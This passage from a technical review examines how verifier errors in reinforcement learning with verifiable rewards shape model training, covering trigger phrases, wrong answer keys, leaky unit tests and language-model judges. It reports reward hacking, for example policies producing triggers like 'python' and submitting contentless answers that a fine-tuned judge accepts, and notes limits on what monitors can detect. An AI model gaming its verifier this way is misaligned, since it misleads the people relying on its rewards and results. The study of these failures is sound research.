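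Adding avoidable false negatives gave mixed results. Adding a rule that rejected a LaTeX formatting code to the keyword rules changed little. In another run, the verifier accepted answers containing "Certainly" but rejected every answer in English, even if it contained "Certainly". Qwen switched to Chinese and stopped writing "Certainly", and its learning was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely. None of these runs paired a trigger with random rejections, so the fall to zero in the four-type example remains a prediction.

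### Conditional advantage

To find out which triggers lead to collapse, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger k as

C(k) = (1/|S_k|) Σ A*(y), summed over the responses y in S_k,

where S_k is the set of sampled responses that contain k, and A* is the GRPO advantage computed from clean rewards. A positive value means that responses with the trigger are correct more often than others to the same problem. For one prompt and a large group, C(k) is the accuracy of triggered responses minus the overall accuracy, divided by √(p(1 − p)). In the four-type example it is zero.

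They sampled 10,240 responses from untrained OLMo and looked for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. Excluding phrases with non-alphabetic tokens left 149 candidates. They trained a separate model with each selected phrase as the trigger, using all 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and a random quarter of the 119 with a negative one.

When the conditional advantage was negative, frequent phrases led to collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear and did little harm. When it was positive, frequent phrases caused accuracy to level off too low. Rare phrases could also spread along with correct answers, and accuracy again levelled off too low.

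The table shows four of these runs. The last column is a rough calculation from the growth rule, not a published result. The calculation assumes every problem starts at OLMo's average accuracy of 16.2%, and treats final accuracy as the share of correct answers among the responses the verifier would have accepted at the start.

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | Growth rule |
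|---|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | 0.59 |

The growth rule is fairly accurate for the two positive triggers but does not predict the collapse. On the same assumption about difficulty, a conditional advantage of −0.13 means that responses with the phrase were about 11% correct at the start, only 5 points below average, which does not suggest a final score of 2%. The behaviour that came with the phrase changed during training. "Reason step by" is part of the prompt's own instructions, and the trained model repeated those instructions over and over without ever giving an answer. Conditional advantage describes the responses that contain a trigger before training, but the trained model may produce the trigger in a different,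 easier way.

The evidence is also limited because each phrase had one training run, 18 runs stopped before the planned 300 steps, and the study covered only one model. "Let me verify" and "reason step by" have nearly the same conditional advantage but opposite outcomes. This fits the claim that frequency matters, but the phrases' meanings could equally explain the difference.

A trigger that works half the time is harmless, which Gupta and Joshi attribute to a low conditional advantage. That cannot be the reason under this definition, because A* is computed from clean rewards and does not depend on how often the trigger works. A simpler explanation is that using the trigger brings less reward on average.

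### What the theory of random errors leaves out

In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi call theory the field's largest gap. The mean-field analysis by Rad and colleagues covers random errors, but Gupta and Joshi found no similar analysis of errors that a policy can exploit under GRPO-style updates. Two other papers from 2026 provide parts of such an analysis.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study exact gradient ascent with a verifier that makes no false negatives. Let h be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Accuracy is then p = V(1 − h), and it changes at the rate

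dp/dt = (1 − h) dV/dt − V dh/dt.

Reward rises while accuracy falls whenever the loss from a growing h outweighs the gain from growing acceptance. To see what makes h grow, let s_G, s_H and s_N be the average score functions of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses. The log-odds of h change at the rate

V(1 − V) [ (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + h ‖s_H − s_G‖² ].

The first term in the brackets, leakage, is positive when the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours wrongly accepted responses over correct ones. The second term, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, is never negative. It grows with h because wrongly accepted responses contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share.

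With three responses and one logit each, the expression reduces to (1 − V)(p_H − p_G), where p_H and p_G are the probabilities of the wrongly accepted and the correct response. This advantage, which an ordinary gradient gives to common types, breaks the tie that held accuracy at 71% in the four-type example. Correct plain responses are the most common accepted type, so they gain share over the others, and accuracy reaches 91% by the time the verifier accepts 98% of responses. If the trigger had started in 30% of wrong responses, triggered answers would have been the most common accepted type, with a probability of 0.24, and would eventually have displaced the correct ones.

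Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it passed. Supervised training first gave the model a mixture of 30% correct, 30% copied and 40% rejected examples. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but 2.2% were correct.

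This verifier never rejected a correct answer, so always answering correctly would have earned the maximum reward, the same as always copying the hint. The collapse shows that this equality does little to prevent a model from learning the shortcut when the shortcut is easier to learn. Copying a hint takes the same skill on every prompt, whereas applying the rules takes different work each time.

Li and colleagues isolated this effect of sharing in a model small enough that they could compute every response probability exactly. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. On each problem the verifier accepted the correct product and one chosen wrong answer, so the false-positive rate was the same in every run. The runs differed in how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

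Before training, about 13% of accepted responses were wrong. When every problem had its own wrong answer, training cut this share to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, the wrong share averaged 16.0% after training and accuracy was 84.0%. Across the ten seeds in the shared case, the wrong share ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median slightly below the starting level. The effect was much clearer with GRPO and groups of eight, where sharing one wrong answer raised the wrong share by 66 percentage points.

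The cause is that all the problems update the same weights. If the verifier accepts "73" on one problem, that update makes "73" more likely on other problems too, and every problem on which the verifier rejects "73" makes it less likely again. Giving each problem its own copy of the network removed the dependence on sharing. Li and colleagues derive an approximate threshold. Sharing makes a wrong answer more likely when the problems that accept it hold a share of the model's probability for that answer that is larger than the current overall pass rate. This share is weighted by how strongly the problems' updates affect one another. A keyword that works on every prompt has a share of 1, so it always clears the threshold.

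The number of errors is therefore a poor guide to which ones to repair. Li and colleagues compared two fixes that removed the same number of pairs of a problem and an accepted wrong answer. Accuracy was 98.7% after removing the shared wrong answer and 90.9% after removing the scattered ones. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points.

Their results also show that a KL penalty does not always help. When training was already suppressing a wrong answer that only one problem accepted, a penalty of weight 0.3 preserved that answer and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty helps when the starting mixture of accepted responses is better than the one training would reach.

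Neither paper closes the gap that Gupta and Joshi describe. Moya and colleagues assume exact gradients and no group normalisation, and Li and colleagues' threshold covers only one of several ways problems affect each other. The experiments used very small models whose shortcuts the researchers had planted.

### Why J measured before training is a poor forecast

An audit at the start of the mixed example would correctly measure J = 0.7, and the theory of random errors would then predict 89% accuracy at t = 5. Actual accuracy is 46%, because the share of wrong responses that contain the trigger has risen from 10% to 94% by then.

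Under the growth rule, both error rates follow simple equations:

da/dt = Var(m | wrong)

db/dt = −Var(m | correct)

dJ/dt = Var(m | correct) − Var(m | wrong).

Each variance measures how much the acceptance probability m varies among responses of the same correctness. Random errors make both variances zero, so J stays constant and an early measurement of it remains valid. Response-dependent false positives can only lower J, whereas response-dependent false negatives can only raise it, which is why the policies in the previous section recovered. For a trigger that always works, da/dt = a(1 − a), so a rises from 10% to 50% by t = 2.2.

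Accuracy still changes at the rate J p(1 − p) with the current J, so in the mixed example it peaks when J crosses zero. Whether accuracy rises or falls at each moment depends on the sign of J at that moment, so the starting value of J does not determine where training ends.

The crossing is sometimes visible in the reward curve. If the verifier rejects a fixed share b of correct answers, a policy that is always right earns 1 − b. A reward above that level means that wrong answers are passing more often than correct ones. In the mixed example, the reward reaches 80% exactly when accuracy peaks. This check requires a separate estimate of b, and it cannot detect the crossing when b = 0. For that case, Moya and colleagues prove that the complete record of prompts, responses and verdicts has the same distribution whichever accepted answers are wrong, so no monitor can detect the errors from the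 record alone.

Error rates can also change without a fixed trigger. Gupta and Joshi report a study, outside reinforcement learning, of a verifier that judges answers without a reference answer. As the model producing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers the verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17%, so a, the share it accepted, rose from 0.32 to 0.83.

When a policy supplies its own rewards, training can reinforce its errors. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) examined rewards based on a majority vote among the policy's own answers. If five of eight responses agree on a wrong answer and one is correct, the vote accepts the five and rejects the correct one. Training then makes the wrong answer more common, which strengthens its majority. They found that errors accumulated over training and shifted towards false positives. In a separate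 arithmetic test, they changed only the direction of the reward errors, keeping the total amount fixed. Final accuracy was lower when the errors were mostly false positives.

These findings are a reason to measure a and b repeatedly on fresh responses. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both rates at the start and end of training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model on rewards from a degraded verifier and also scores every response with an exact verifier, which shows the gap between reward and correctness at each step.

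### Occasional use of a true verifier

If an accurate verifier exists but is impractical to run at every step, training can alternate between it and the faulty one. Egashira and colleagues tried using the true verifier once every 10 steps and once every 2. Using it every 10 steps made the plateaus more like delays. With "python", accuracy still collapsed on that schedule, though slightly more slowly, and the true verifier was needed every 2 steps to prevent the collapse.

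When training uses the true verifier on every 10th step, a trigger that always fools the faulty one works 90% of the time on average. Using the true verifier on every second step lowers this to 50%. The results are consistent with those for unreliable triggers, where "python" caused no full collapse when it worked 80% of the time and almost no harm when it worked 50% of the time.

In most cases the models kept producing the trigger, and the faulty verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 1, but the trigger came to appear alongside correct reasoning. Because the faulty verifier then accepted every answer, the training steps that used it contributed almost no gradient, and the remaining steps trained the model on true rewards.

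That mechanism works only if the model still produces some correct answers at the next true step. If only 1% of responses are correct, 96% of groups of four contain no correct response, and the true verifier gives all four the same reward, zero. A collapse within a few steps can therefore leave the true verifier with almost no correct responses to reinforce. This would explain why the "python" runs needed the true verifier so much more often, although the experiments do not test this directly.

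Moya and colleagues instead checked a random share of the accepted responses against true labels at each step and added a correction that lowers the probability of the wrong ones. They removed the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate, so that probability moves from wrongly accepted responses to correct ones. On the digit task, where ordinary GRPO ended at 2.2% accuracy, training with the correction reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted response and 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them.

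## Wrong answer keys, incomplete tests and model judges

In practice, many verifier errors affect only particular prompts. An answer key may be wrong for one problem in ten, or unit tests may miss the most common bug in one coding task. A policy cannot avoid these errors by changing its style, because it does not choose its prompts. The harm depends largely on whether the policy already produces the answers that the verifier wrongly accepts.

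### Error rates that vary by prompt

Suppose the errors on each prompt are random, but the rates a(x) and b(x) differ between prompts. Write V*(x) for the policy's accuracy on prompt x, and J(x) for 1 − a(x) − b(x). The affine identity holds on each prompt separately, so

∇V = E_x[ J(x) ∇V*(x) ],

where the average runs over the training prompts. Each prompt's gradient keeps its direction if J(x) is positive, but prompts with a low J(x) count for less. With GRPO, the factor is κ(x) instead of J(x).

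A policy that answers every prompt correctly is still optimal if J(x) is positive everywhere. But most models cannot answer every prompt correctly, and a habit that helps on some prompts may hurt on others. Suppose that double-checking each step raises accuracy on algebra from 60% to 80%, but makes geometry answers run past the length limit, so accuracy there falls from 70% to 60%. With equal numbers of algebra and geometry prompts, the habit raises average accuracy by 5 points. If J(x) is 0.3 on algebra and 0.9 on geometry, the observed reward rises by 6 points on algebra and falls by 9 on geometry. The average observed reward therefore falls by 1.5 points, and training removes a habit that clean rewards would have reinforced.

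If the checker rejects every geometry answer, right or wrong, J(x) is zero for geometry prompts, so they contribute no gradient. Whether training keeps the habit then depends only on its effect on algebra. Gupta and Joshi conclude that errors tied to inputs the policy cannot trigger either erode accuracy gradually or do limited damage. Both outcomes are possible under the formula, depending on how many prompts have a low or negative J(x) and how much training on them conflicts with training on the rest.

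### Flipping the rewards for whole questions

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) inverted the rewards of all four responses to each question with probability f. The inverted questions have a J(x) of −1, so the average J is 1 − 2f, as with the whole-group flips described earlier. They trained on 57,000 mathematics problems without a KL penalty.

| Model | f | Average J | Result on MATH-500 |
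|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 | 1.0 | Peak of 75.85% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.4 | 0.2 | Peak of 72.02% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.5 | 0 | Training collapsed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3 | 0.4 | Accuracy fell to 0 |

The Qwen results match the predicted signs, with learning at J = 0.2 and none at J = 0. The speed is harder to explain, because learning with a plain gradient at J = 0.2 should be five times slower than with error-free rewards, yet Qwen-2.5-7B rose from about 5% to 72% within 150 steps. The smaller Qwen-2.5-3B also learned with 40% flips, but noticeably more slowly than the 7B model.

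Scores rose quickly partly because Qwen needed very little information about correctness. In a separate run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded only phrases typical of careful reasoning. That run peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the model reasoned for so long that it ran out of space for an answer. The peak was 5.6 points higher with clean rewards and 1.8 points higher with 40% of rewards flipped. Comparing peaks is rough, but it suggests that the flips removed much of the benefit of checking answers.

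Lv and colleagues infer that responses with wrong answers still contain reasoning worth rewarding. The phrase experiment supports that idea, but the results of the flip experiment can be explained without it. When 40% of rewards are flipped (f = 0.4), correct responses still pass 60% of the time and wrong ones 40%, so the average update favours correct answers.

Gupta and Joshi point out that Llama's collapse contradicts the simple prediction that J = 0.4 should only slow learning. Sampling noise may explain the collapse. If a model answers 5% of questions correctly and f = 0.3, about 89% of the responses that earn a reward are wrong. Qwen started in a similar position but improved quickly, perhaps because it mainly had to learn the answer format. Llama learned less even from clean rewards, so it would have spent longer at low accuracy, where rewards are noisiest.

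The training method may have added to the noise. Lv and colleagues used PPO, which subtracts the reward predicted by a second network, the critic, instead of the group's mean. The critic has no information about which questions have flipped rewards, so on a question that the policy always answers correctly, its best prediction is the average reward, which is 0.6 at f = 0.4. All four correct responses then receive +0.4 if the rewards are not flipped and −0.6 if they are. GRPO would give them zero in both cases, so whole-question flips should do more harm under PPO than under GRPO.

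### What a wrong answer key teaches

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, but the key says 15. The checker accepts every response that ends in 15 and rejects all others, including those that end in 12. On this prompt, b is 1, a is the share of wrong responses that give 15, and J(x) is −a. The false positives all fall on one answer, so they are not random. The wrong key therefore causes rejections that the policy cannot avoid and also creates a trigger, the answer 15.

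If the policy gives the answer in the key with probability k, its average reward on the prompt is k. Under the growth rule, k grows at the rate k(1 − k), and every other answer loses probability in proportion to its current probability. The table shows how a policy that starts at 20% accuracy changes under two wrong keys. One key lists a mistake that the policy initially makes 30% of the time, and the other lists an answer that it initially gives once in a thousand responses.

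| Training time | Common mistake: key's answer | Common mistake: accuracy | Rare answer: key's answer | Rare answer: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 20% | 0.1% | 20% |
| 1.39 | 63% | 11% | 0.4% | 19.9% |
| 3 | 90% | 3% | 2.0% | 19.6% |

Sampling responses in groups widens the difference. Among groups of 16, 99.7% contain the common mistake at least once, but only 1.6% contain the rare answer. In the other 98.4%, every response is rejected and the group contributes nothing to training. Training therefore reinforces a mistake when the key matches one the model often makes, and learns almost nothing from the prompt when the key is an answer the model rarely gives.

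### Training on the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on keys of the second kind. They began with the wrong keys from *Spurious Rewards*, which are answers from the same model that had been marked incorrect. They checked 20 by hand and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had missed an equivalent form.

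They then asked GPT-5 Pro to list all valid answers to each problem and removed the problems whose "wrong" key matched one, which cut 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. They trained with GRPO, using 16 responses per problem, no KL penalty and three passes through the data.

| Share of wrong keys | Loss relative to clean keys |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 points |
| 50% | More than 3 points on MATH-500 |
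| 100% | 9.8 points |

The drop in scores grew steadily with the share of wrong keys. In the main comparison, training only on wrong keys lowered scores by 9.0 points on MATH-500, and by 10.0 and 8.5 points on AIME and AMC, two sets of competition problems. The model also wrote shorter solutions, averaging 932 tokens on AIME compared with 1,343 with clean keys.

The model learned its own mistakes easily, as the reward curve shows. Its average training reward was 149% higher with wrong keys than with clean ones. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which the model earns rewards for answers it already favours and explores less. This agrees with the table for a common mistake.

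According to the algebra, accuracy on a problem with a wrong answer key should fall towards zero, but the damage was smaller on the benchmarks, which use different problems. The model's mistakes vary between problems, so the updates that reward them have little in common. However, every accepted response has a readable final answer in the required format. This would explain why training on wrong keys alone still raised the model's single-attempt score above its level before training, though the score ended 1.2 to 5.6 points below that of a run that rewarded only the format. With several attempts per problem, the model scored lower than before training, by up to 6.1 points.

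The corrected data also weakens an earlier claim of robustness. *Spurious Rewards* reported that training with wrong keys came within about 5 points of training with clean keys on MATH-500, but Zhu and Kang found a gap of 9.0 points. Correct answers among the "wrong" keys probably explain only part of this difference. If the loss rises roughly linearly with the share of wrong keys, having 16.4% of the keys correct would reduce it by about 1.5 points. Differences between the two training setups could explain the rest.

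### Why random keys did more damage

When Zhu and Kang replaced the answer keys with random answers, such as whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. They stopped these runs after two passes because performance was collapsing. The drop was unexpected because keys that the model rarely matches should have had little effect.

The optimiser may explain the discrepancy. Each step used 16 responses to each of 64 problems, or 1,024 in total. If the model matches a random key once in a thousand responses, about one response per step earns a reward. GRPO gives that response a weight of 3.87 and each of the other 15 in its group a weight of −0.26. The rest of the batch contributes almost nothing, so a single wrong answer that happens to match the key determines the direction of the update.

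With plain SGD, the resulting step would be small, but Adam and AdamW rescale gradients and can turn a long series of tiny, unrelated ones into steps of nearly normal size. If Zhu and Kang used one of these optimisers, as is usual, the policy would have drifted from its starting point, with no correct answers to counteract the drift. Repeating the run with plain SGD, at a learning rate that works with correct answer keys, would test this explanation.

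### Why knowing the error rate did not help

Zhu and Kang also tested the forward correction by Cai and colleagues, giving it the true noise rate. With 50% wrong keys, neither the correction nor four other modified algorithms did better than uncorrected GRPO, and all five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with clean keys. Zhu and Kang attribute the correction's failure to its assumption that errors don't depend on the question.

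Another, simpler reason, given earlier, is that the forward correction leaves the average gradient unchanged. The test also may not have applied the correction as its inventors intended. According to the published settings, every algorithm used GRPO's advantage formula, and only Dr. GRPO skipped division by the standard deviation. If the forward-corrected run normalised its rewards in the usual way, the normalisation would have erased the correction.

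Knowing the exact error rates for each prompt would not fix a wrong answer key. In the example with the common mistake, 80% of responses are wrong, including the 30% that match the key, so a(x) is 0.375 and J(x) is −0.375. The backward correction (R − a)/J gives −1.67 to the key's answer and +1 to everything else. Training would make the key's answer less likely but would reward the correct answer and the other wrong answers equally. Accuracy would rise from 20% to 0.2/0.7 = 29% and no further, because the error rates contain no information about which of the remaining answers is correct.

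### Human errors in database queries

The same study measured the effect of ordinary annotation mistakes. In Text2SQL tasks, a model turns a question into a database query, and the checker compares the query's results with those of a reference query. Zhu and Kang took 600 training examples from BIRD, a widely used collection, and found that 372 (62%) needed correction. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, separately on the original and the corrected examples.

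Training on the originals lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points. The test questions came from a separately corrected set, so errors in the test are unlikely to explain the gap. Forward correction again did not consistently improve results, and with GPT-OSS-120B it did significantly worse than uncorrected GRPO.

These examples probably mix all the kinds of key described above. Some faulty reference queries return results that no sensible query would match, so the model learns nothing from the prompt. Others reflect a misreading that the model shares, so training reinforces the mistake. A faulty query can also return the same results as a correct one, and then answers are still graded correctly. The 62% is therefore not a false-negative rate, and the algebra predicts the direction of the loss but not its size.

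### Rule checkers that reject correct answers

Rule-based checkers in mathematics, by contrast, rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the audit of 226,000 rejected responses described earlier. The audit counted a rejection as wrong only if two language models agreed that the answer was correct, and a manual check of 200 such cases found one mistake. It found that 38.5% of rejections were wrong, but b is the share of correct answers that are rejected. The researchers generated four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, or about a million in total. If nearly all of them contained a readable answer, the checker accepted about 770,000 and wrongly rejected 87,000, so b was roughly 10%.

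The rate was higher in the training runs, which used 5,000 hard problems. About 20% of all responses were correct but rejected. Early in training, the checker accepted no response for 50% of the prompts, while the language models accepted none for only 35%. About 15% of the prompts gave no training signal only because the checker rejected correct responses.

To correct these rejections, Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that reviews only the answers the rule checker rejects. They compared the two rewards on problems known to produce false negatives. The table shows accuracy after training, in percent. HardVerify-Math is a test set of 250 problems they selected because rule checkers have trouble with the answers.

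| Test set | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | With TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the gain in the average comes from HardVerify-Math, and the other three test sets improve by a mean of only 0.2 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gained 4.8 points on AMC, but AMC scores are multiples of 1/83, so that gain is four questions.

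This pattern matches a domain where J(x) is near zero and the policy cannot guess the wording of the answer key. Training with the rule checker therefore leaves the policy weaker on such problems and nearly unaffected on others.

TinyV's verdicts lowered the scores of three of the four models that Cai and colleagues trained. The choice of problems may explain why these results differ from those of Xu and colleagues, who trained on problems with frequent false negatives. Cai and colleagues used DeepScaleR, where most answers are easy to compare, so TinyV had few wrong rejections to correct, and the harm from its own false positives may have outweighed the benefit of its corrections.

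Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found evidence that such losses do more than delay learning. Adding a language-model judge to review the rule checker's rejections raised Qwen2.5-7B's best average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3. If rejecting correct answers only slowed learning, the gap should have closed with further training, but it did not. They also found that rule checkers reject more correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solve problems whose answers are harder to compare. The false-negative rate can therefore rise during training even if the policy's style stays the same.

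### Unit tests that accept wrong programs

Incomplete unit tests produce false positives. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes a training study of naturally occurring test errors, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps with five seeds. One set of runs used MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and the other used only the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. Zhang fixed the main analyses in advance and repeated the design with two other small models.

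The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new tasks the runs with the extra tests finished only 0.20 points ahead, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.75. The false-positive rate stayed flat during training for two of the three models and declined for the third. It did not grow when training was continued to twice as many steps.

Zhang also reviewed all 2,821 programs from the first model that were rewarded for passing the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. Failing the extra tests therefore didn't always mean a program was wrong, and the true false-positive rate was lower than a comparison of the two test sets suggests.

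These errors depend on the response, since the same tests accept the same wrong program every time. If 20% of the programs for a single task start out correct and another 10% are wrong but pass, both kinds earn full reward. The algebra predicts that they keep their 2:1 ratio, so accuracy on that task levels off at 67%. The share of accepted programs that are wrong stays constant, which fits the flat rates that Zhang observed.

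The small effect on new tasks fits the result by Li and colleagues on shared wrong answers. In the largest group of false positives, all 55 wrong programs were different, so rewarding one taught the policy little that would pass on another task, unlike rewarding a keyword that works on every task. However, accuracy on new tasks is weak evidence of whether the policy kept its wrong programs on the training tasks, and the per-task plateau could exist without affecting the headline result.

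Zhang's results cover short tasks and models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. A stronger policy might find a shortcut that passes many weak test suites, such as writing code only for the inputs that tests usually contain. The errors would then share a cause, so the flat error rates would no longer be a good guide.

A small audit before training predicted where the errors would occur. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Across tasks, this count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the number of false positives later rewarded in training. The audit worked here because the errors already existed in the untrained model's programs and training did not create new ones.

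### Judges that the policy learns to exploit

The judge that helped Huang and colleagues was an untuned language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which they then fine-tuned on examples of correct and incorrect answers. On a fixed set of answers that the rule checker had rejected, fine-tuning raised the judge's recall (the share of correct answers it accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. Both improvements should have made it a better source of reward.

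| Verifier | Best average score | Training reward compared with GPT-4o's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0 | Stayed close |
| Rules and untuned judge | 57.3 | Stayed close |
| Rules and fine-tuned judge | 55.6 | Rose far above after about 450 steps |

With the fine-tuned judge, the policy eventually stopped solving problems and submitted answers with no mathematical content, which the judge accepted. The training reward rose sharply, while the share of responses that GPT-4o marked correct fell sharply. As with "python" in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, the policy found a trigger that worked on many prompts and used it instead of attempting the problem, which led to the same collapse.

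The growth rule also helps explain why the exploit appeared so late. Suppose one response in a million contains a trigger that always passes, while other responses pass 60% of the time. The ratio of triggered to other responses grows as exp(0.4t), so triggered responses make up half of all responses at t = 34.5. Their share stays below 1% until t = 23, two-thirds of that time. Someone watching the average reward would see nothing unusual for most of the run and then a sudden jump. The actual timing also depends on luck, because the policy must first produce the trigger by chance.

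Huang and colleagues later tested judges with a range of deliberately empty or misleading answers. The results do not fully explain why the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge but not the untuned one. The policy had discovered two kinds of answer that fooled judges. One fooled the fine-tuned judge in 29.5% of tests and the untuned judge in 23.6%. The other fooled the fine-tuned judge in 10.6% of tests and the untuned judge in 20.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit the untuned judge.

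Average success rates may also be the wrong measure, because each kind of answer had several variants and a policy needs only one that works well. A variant that passes 30% of the time earns more reward on average than a real attempt only on problems that the policy solves less than 30% of the time. A test of a judge would be more informative if it reported both the best variant's success rate and the policy's own pass rate on each problem.

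Judges that output a verdict without first writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool. The best of these, xVerify-3B-Ia, accepted at most 1.1% of the misleading answers in each of the six main categories. Huang and colleagues used it in another training run, where the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts and accuracy did not collapse.
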